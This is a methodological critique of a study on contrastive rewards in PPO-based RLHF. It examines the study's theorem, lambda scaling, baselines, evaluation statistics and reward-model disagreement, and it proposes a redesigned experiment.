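If five stored responses score 1.0, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.2, their average is 1.6, and a new response that scores 2.0 earns 0.4.

Subtracting the stored average is worth trying because a reward model's scores are comparable only within a prompt. The model may score every response to one prompt around 5 and every response to another around −2. PPO's value model has to learn these offsets, and the subtraction removes most of them.

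Like any constant per prompt, though, the stored average doesn't change which policy is best. Any benefit has to come from easier training. Shen and colleagues claim more than this, including that the method penalizes uncertain rewards. They rely on a theorem for rewards of 0 or 1, which gives the average contrastive reward on a prompt as

(1 − c₀ − c₁) × P(the two scores differ) × (2p − 1)

Here c₀ and c₁ are the reward model's error rates on bad and good responses, and p is the share of the policy's responses that are good. The theorem is false as stated. Suppose the reward model makes no errors and training hasn't started, so the policy and the SFT model both write good responses 80% of the time. The average contrastive reward must then be zero, but the formula gives 1 × 0.32 × 0.6 = 0.19. The proof assumes that the two scores are equally likely to differ whether the policy's response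 is good or bad. In this example, they differ 20% of the time when it is good and 80% when it is bad.

Shen and colleagues also multiply the contrastive reward by λ, the running average of the raw reward divided by the running average of the contrastive reward, and this could matter more than the subtraction. If those averages are 2.0 and 0.4, λ is 5, and the reward gap between two responses to the same prompt becomes five times as large. The KL coefficient stays at 0.05, so the objective has the same optimum as one with unscaled rewards and a coefficient of 0.01. The contrastive arm may therefore have won partly because its KL penalty was weaker relative to the reward. At the start of training, the average contrastive reward is close to zero, so λ could be very large or negative. Shen and colleagues don't explain how their code handles this.

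They also found that a common form of reward scaling, dividing by the running standard deviation, hurt training, so they dropped it. They don't say whether they also dropped it for the PPO baseline.

### Baselines in later methods

RLOO computes its baseline from responses sampled from the current policy, so the baseline rises as the policy improves, whereas a baseline from stored SFT scores stays fixed. *REINFORCE++* subtracts the average reward of the whole batch, which requires only one response per prompt but uses the same baseline for easy and hard prompts. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) also samples from the current policy, but weights each reward by response length when computing the baseline. If a 100-token response gets a reward of 1 and a 300-token response gets 0, the baseline is 0.25 instead of the unweighted average of 0.5.

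Newer methods for reasoning tasks have returned to stored responses while allowing for the policy's improvement. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, sample eight responses per prompt from the reference model and calculate

V = β log [ (1/8) Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/β) ]

V estimates the highest reward, after the KL penalty, that any policy could reach on the prompt. If two of the eight answers are correct and β is 0.5, V is 0.48, while the average reward is 0.25. Training then needs only one fresh response per prompt. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it took 11 hours, compared with about 20 for PPO and GRPO, and reached similar accuracy.

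*BASIS* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also starts from stored responses, but it adjusts the estimates at every step to fit the current policy's rewards and shares information between prompts in a batch. At one checkpoint, its baseline had 69% less squared error than the batch average and was more accurate than GRPO-type baselines that used eight fresh responses.

Stored responses can therefore provide a useful baseline. But these two papers used checkable answers and different losses, so they support contrastive rewards in PPO only indirectly.

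### The design and DPO's missing settings

The main experiments use Llama 7B and three preference datasets: HH-RLHF, Reddit summaries and a safety dataset from Peking University (PKU). All arms start from the same kind of SFT model, and the researchers divide the held-out prompts into validation and test sets. GPT-4 judges each pair of answers in both orders, and inconsistent verdicts count as a tie. Three people then vote on GPT-4's ties. This evaluation uses 100 helpfulness prompts, 100 harmlessness prompts and 100 summaries, according to the text. Two public reward models also judge answers to 500 HH-RLHF prompts and 500 PKU prompts, along with 200 summaries.

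The appendix gives PPO's learning rates, batch size, KL coefficient and sampling temperature. It gives no β, learning rate or number of epochs for DPO and describes no hyperparameter search for any arm, so readers can't tell from the paper whether the DPO runs were well tuned.

There is some reason to doubt it. In a separate experiment with Mistral 7B, DPO lowered the starting model's MT-Bench score from 6.83 to 6.68. Later work also shows that DPO can do well on HH-RLHF. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on the dataset's helpfulness data, and DPO finished with a win rate of about 74% against the SFT model, compared with 52% for GRPO on raw rewards. The base model and judge were different, so their result doesn't show how a tuned DPO arm would have done in the 2024 study.

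The paper also lacks a continued-SFT arm, repeated seeds, KL measurements and answer lengths, which limits what the comparison can establish. Shen and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the highest validation reward. If that reward came from the reward model used in training, they may have picked an overoptimized checkpoint.

### How much of the human result came from people

The results labelled "human" combine GPT-4's clear verdicts with people's votes on the remaining prompts. Subtracting GPT-4's wins and losses from the combined totals gives the people's votes. The table shows this subtraction for the contrastive arm against PPO. The counts assume 102 prompts for each HH-RLHF subset, which fits the published percentages better than 100 does, and 300 prompts for PKU, which also fits them.

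| Task | GPT-4's wins and losses | People's wins and losses | Combined wins minus losses, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 22–11 | 11–4 | +18 (5 to 31) |
| Helpfulness | 21–11 | 28–19 | +19 (2 to 35) |
| Summaries | 39–12 | 20–19 | +28 (10 to 46) |
| PKU safety | 74–53 | 36–39 | +6 (−3 to 15) |

Three of the four combined intervals exclude zero, and two results remain significant after Holm's correction for four tests. People judged only the prompts that GPT-4 left undecided. They preferred the contrastive arm 95 times to 81, a difference well within chance (z = 1.1) and unsurprising for such prompts. Most of the reported lead therefore comes from GPT-4 verdicts that no person checked. If GPT-4 favoured longer answers regardless of the order in which they were shown, this procedure would not reveal it.

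The combined lead over DPO is 59 points on helpfulness and 23 on summaries, both clearly above zero. The leads of 12 points on harmlessness and 2 on PKU could be due to chance.

The helpfulness row above uses figures from the paper's test of different values of k. The main results instead give 58% wins, 7% ties and 35% losses against PPO, the same percentages as for summaries against DPO. Unlike the other helpfulness results, these percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 102. The PDF and HTML versions both give these figures, so this is probably a copying error in the paper itself.

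### Two reward models that disagree

The next table gives the contrastive arm's win rate under each reward-model judge.

| Data | Opponent | UltraRM | PairRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | SFT | 74.8% | 71.8% |
| HH-RLHF | DPO | 75.2% | 70.5% |
| HH-RLHF | PPO | 54.4% | 77.2% |
| Summaries | SFT | 97.5% | 71.3% |
| Summaries | DPO | 80.0% | 68.3% |
| Summaries | PPO | 74.0% | 75.5% |
| PKU safety | SFT | 65.8% | 72.0% |
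| PKU safety | DPO | 66.8% | 70.3% |
| PKU safety | PPO | 51.8% | 76.3% |

On HH-RLHF, the 95% interval for the win rate against PPO is 50% to 59% under UltraRM and 74% to 81% under PairRM. The choice of prompts can't explain a gap this large.

The two judges also rank the baselines differently. PPO is the hardest baseline to beat on every dataset under UltraRM, but the easiest under PairRM, easier even than the SFT model. If PairRM's ranking is correct, ordinary PPO probably made the model worse, and contrastive rewards fixed the problem. If UltraRM's is correct, PPO was already working, and the new method added little on HH-RLHF or PKU. The paper doesn't compare PPO directly with SFT or DPO, which would have helped to decide between these explanations.

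The combined GPT-4 and human results fit UltraRM better. On all four tasks, the contrastive arm's lead over SFT was at least as large as its lead over PPO. If PPO had damaged the model, we would expect the lead over PPO to be larger. Shen and colleagues argue that both reward models should be accurate because both learned from UltraFeedback, a large, high-quality dataset, but the two models disagreed despite sharing that training data.

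PairRM's results are also oddly similar across datasets. With PairRM as judge, the win rate against each opponent varies by at most about 2 points, while with UltraRM the win rate against SFT varies by 32. PairRM's scores may depend on some feature of the answers that has little to do with the task, such as length or style. The first check would be to read a sample of the answers on which the two judges disagree.

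### The effect of k

The average of k stored rewards is a noisy estimate of the SFT model's true average reward on a prompt. Let s² be the variance of rewards among responses to one prompt, and τ² the variance of the true averages across prompts. At the start of training, raw rewards have variance τ² + s², and contrastive rewards, which subtract the estimated average, have variance s² + s²/k. Subtracting therefore reduces the variance only if τ² is larger than s²/k, which means τ² must exceed s² when k = 1 but only s²/5 when k = 5.

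Shen and colleagues tested k = 1, 3 and 5 and concluded that more stored responses generally help. The first three rows below give wins minus losses against PPO, in percentage points, judged by GPT-4 and people. The last three give win rates under UltraRM. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Task | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | +16 (1 to 31) | +12 (−2 to 26) | +18 (5 to 31) |
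| Helpfulness | +3 (−14 to 20) | +15 (−2 to 32) | +19 (2 to 35) |
| Summaries, signs as reported | +3 (−15 to 21) | +15 (−3 to 33) | +28 (10 to 46) |
| HH-RLHF, UltraRM | 49% (45 to 54) | 52% (48 to 57) | 54% (50 to 59) |
| Summaries, UltraRM | 74% (68 to 80) | 81% (76 to 86) | 80% (74 to 86) |
| PKU safety, UltraRM | 51% (47 to 56) | 51% (47 to 56) | 52% (47 to 56) |

When the results are treated as independent samples, no change between consecutive values of k is statistically significant, and neither is any change from k = 1 to k = 5. The largest change, 25 points on summaries, has z = 1.9. A paired test on the same prompts might be more sensitive, but it would need the individual verdicts. UltraRM's average reward was highest at k = 3 on all three datasets. There also appears to have been only one training run for each value of k, so even a significant difference could have come from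 the random seed.

The paper's column heading gives the order as wins, losses and ties, but the reported margins and the matching rows in the main results fit the order wins, ties and losses. Even with that correction, the summary rows for k = 1 (42/13/45) and k = 3 (34/17/49) give losses of 3 and 15 points, while the paper reports gains of the same size.

Either the wins and losses in those rows are swapped or the signs of the margins are wrong, and only the original verdicts can show which. A swap seems more likely because UltraRM's scores favoured the contrastive arm at both values of k, so the table above assumes one. If the wins and losses are correct as printed, the method lost to PPO at k = 1 and k = 3, and the jump to k = 5 is far larger than expected by chance (z = 3.4).

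The summary row for k = 5 adds up to 103%. Changing its ties from 13% to 10% would make it 100%. The same model's win rate under UltraRM is 80% in the test of k but 74% in the main results, although the average reward is identical.

Later studies suggest that the value of extra stored responses depends on how the method uses them. Fu and colleagues pass the difference between the new and stored scores through a logistic function, which limits the reward to between 0 and 1. Varying the number of stored responses from one to ten made little difference, but removing the comparison with them made results much worse. Their test set had 256 prompts, so they could have missed a difference of several points.

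*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) replaces a response's reward with the share of reference responses that score no higher. With one reference response, this share can only be 0 or 1, so adding more makes it more precise. Adding reference responses steadily improved results when the training responses came from the reference model. When they came from a stronger model, one to three reference responses were enough, because most training responses already scored near the top.

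### Do hard prompts gain most?

Shen and colleagues also report that contrastive rewards help most on hard prompts. They split prompts into two groups by the average reward of the stored SFT responses, then compared rewards before and after PPO in each group. This finding seems to conflict with the conclusion they draw from their theorem, that the method gives hard prompts less weight.

A split like this can produce the same pattern without any training. Some prompts land in the low group because the SFT model is bad at them, and others because their stored responses scored low by chance. New responses to this second set of prompts will usually score higher because of regression to the mean.

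Suppose the true average rewards of prompts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and responses to the same prompt vary around that average with the same standard deviation. With one stored response per prompt, the half of prompts with the lower stored rewards averages −1.13. New responses from the same untrained model would average −0.56 on those prompts, an apparent gain of about 0.56. The upper half would appear to lose as much. With five stored responses per prompt, the apparent gain shrinks to 0.15.

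The paper doesn't say whether the "before" rewards came from the responses used for grouping. If they did, the gains reported for the low group are overstated. The overstatement would be the same for ordinary PPO and the contrastive arm if both used the same groups and starting scores, so comparing the two arms would still be fair.

The control uses two separate sets of SFT responses, one to group the prompts and the other to measure the starting reward. A third set can stand in for a trained model's responses. Since there has been no further training, both groups should show an average gain close to zero.

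Even with this control, a low average reward may not mean that a prompt is hard, since it may only reflect the reward model's offset for that prompt. A better measure of difficulty is the share of SFT responses that a separate judge finds acceptable. Hard prompts may also gain more simply because they have more room for improvement, so it is more useful to test whether they gain more with contrastive rewards than with ordinary PPO.

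### A redesigned study

The new version would use a current 8-billion-parameter model and two datasets, HH-RLHF and the Reddit summaries. All arms would share one SFT checkpoint per dataset, and the PPO arms would also share a reward model and scale rewards the same way, except where the table lists a difference.

| Arm | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | SFT model | Whether ordinary PPO works |
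| PPO with rewards multiplied by 5 | PPO | Larger rewards and a relatively weaker KL penalty |
| PPO minus the average of five stored rewards, without λ | PPO | The stored baseline itself |
| The same, with one stored reward | Five stored rewards | The effect of k |
| The same, with the five-response averages shuffled among prompts | Five stored rewards | Whether each baseline must belong to its own prompt |
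| PPO minus the average of five fresh rewards | Five stored rewards | Whether the baseline should keep up with the policy |
| DPO on the stored pairs | Five stored rewards | The new method against a tuned offline alternative |

1. Give every arm the same number of tuning runs. Matrenok and colleagues are a good model here: they trained 225 models for each of four algorithms, used separate training, validation and test sets, and reported three seeds.
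2. Name the stored baseline without λ against PPO as the main comparison, and run three new seeds of every arm.
3. Save checkpoints and compare arms both at equal KL and at their best validation results, using a judge that played no part in training.
4. Test on 1,000 prompts per dataset. The lead over PPO on HH-RLHF and summaries was 18 to 28 points, equivalent to win rates of 59% to 64% with ties counted as half. Under the spreads assumed for the example study, this design could detect effects of that size.
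5. Have people judge 300 random answer pairs from the main comparison, including pairs on which the model judge gave a clear verdict.
6. Compare PPO directly with SFT and DPO under every judge, and read the answers on which the judges disagree.
7. Use separate SFT responses for grouping prompts and measuring their starting rewards.
8. Publish the verdict on every prompt, so that readers can resolve swapped columns.

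Seven trained arms, three seeds and two datasets make 42 final runs, plus tuning. A team that can't do them all should keep the PPO arm with larger rewards. If that arm does as well as the original method with λ, the stored responses may have contributed little to the reported gain.
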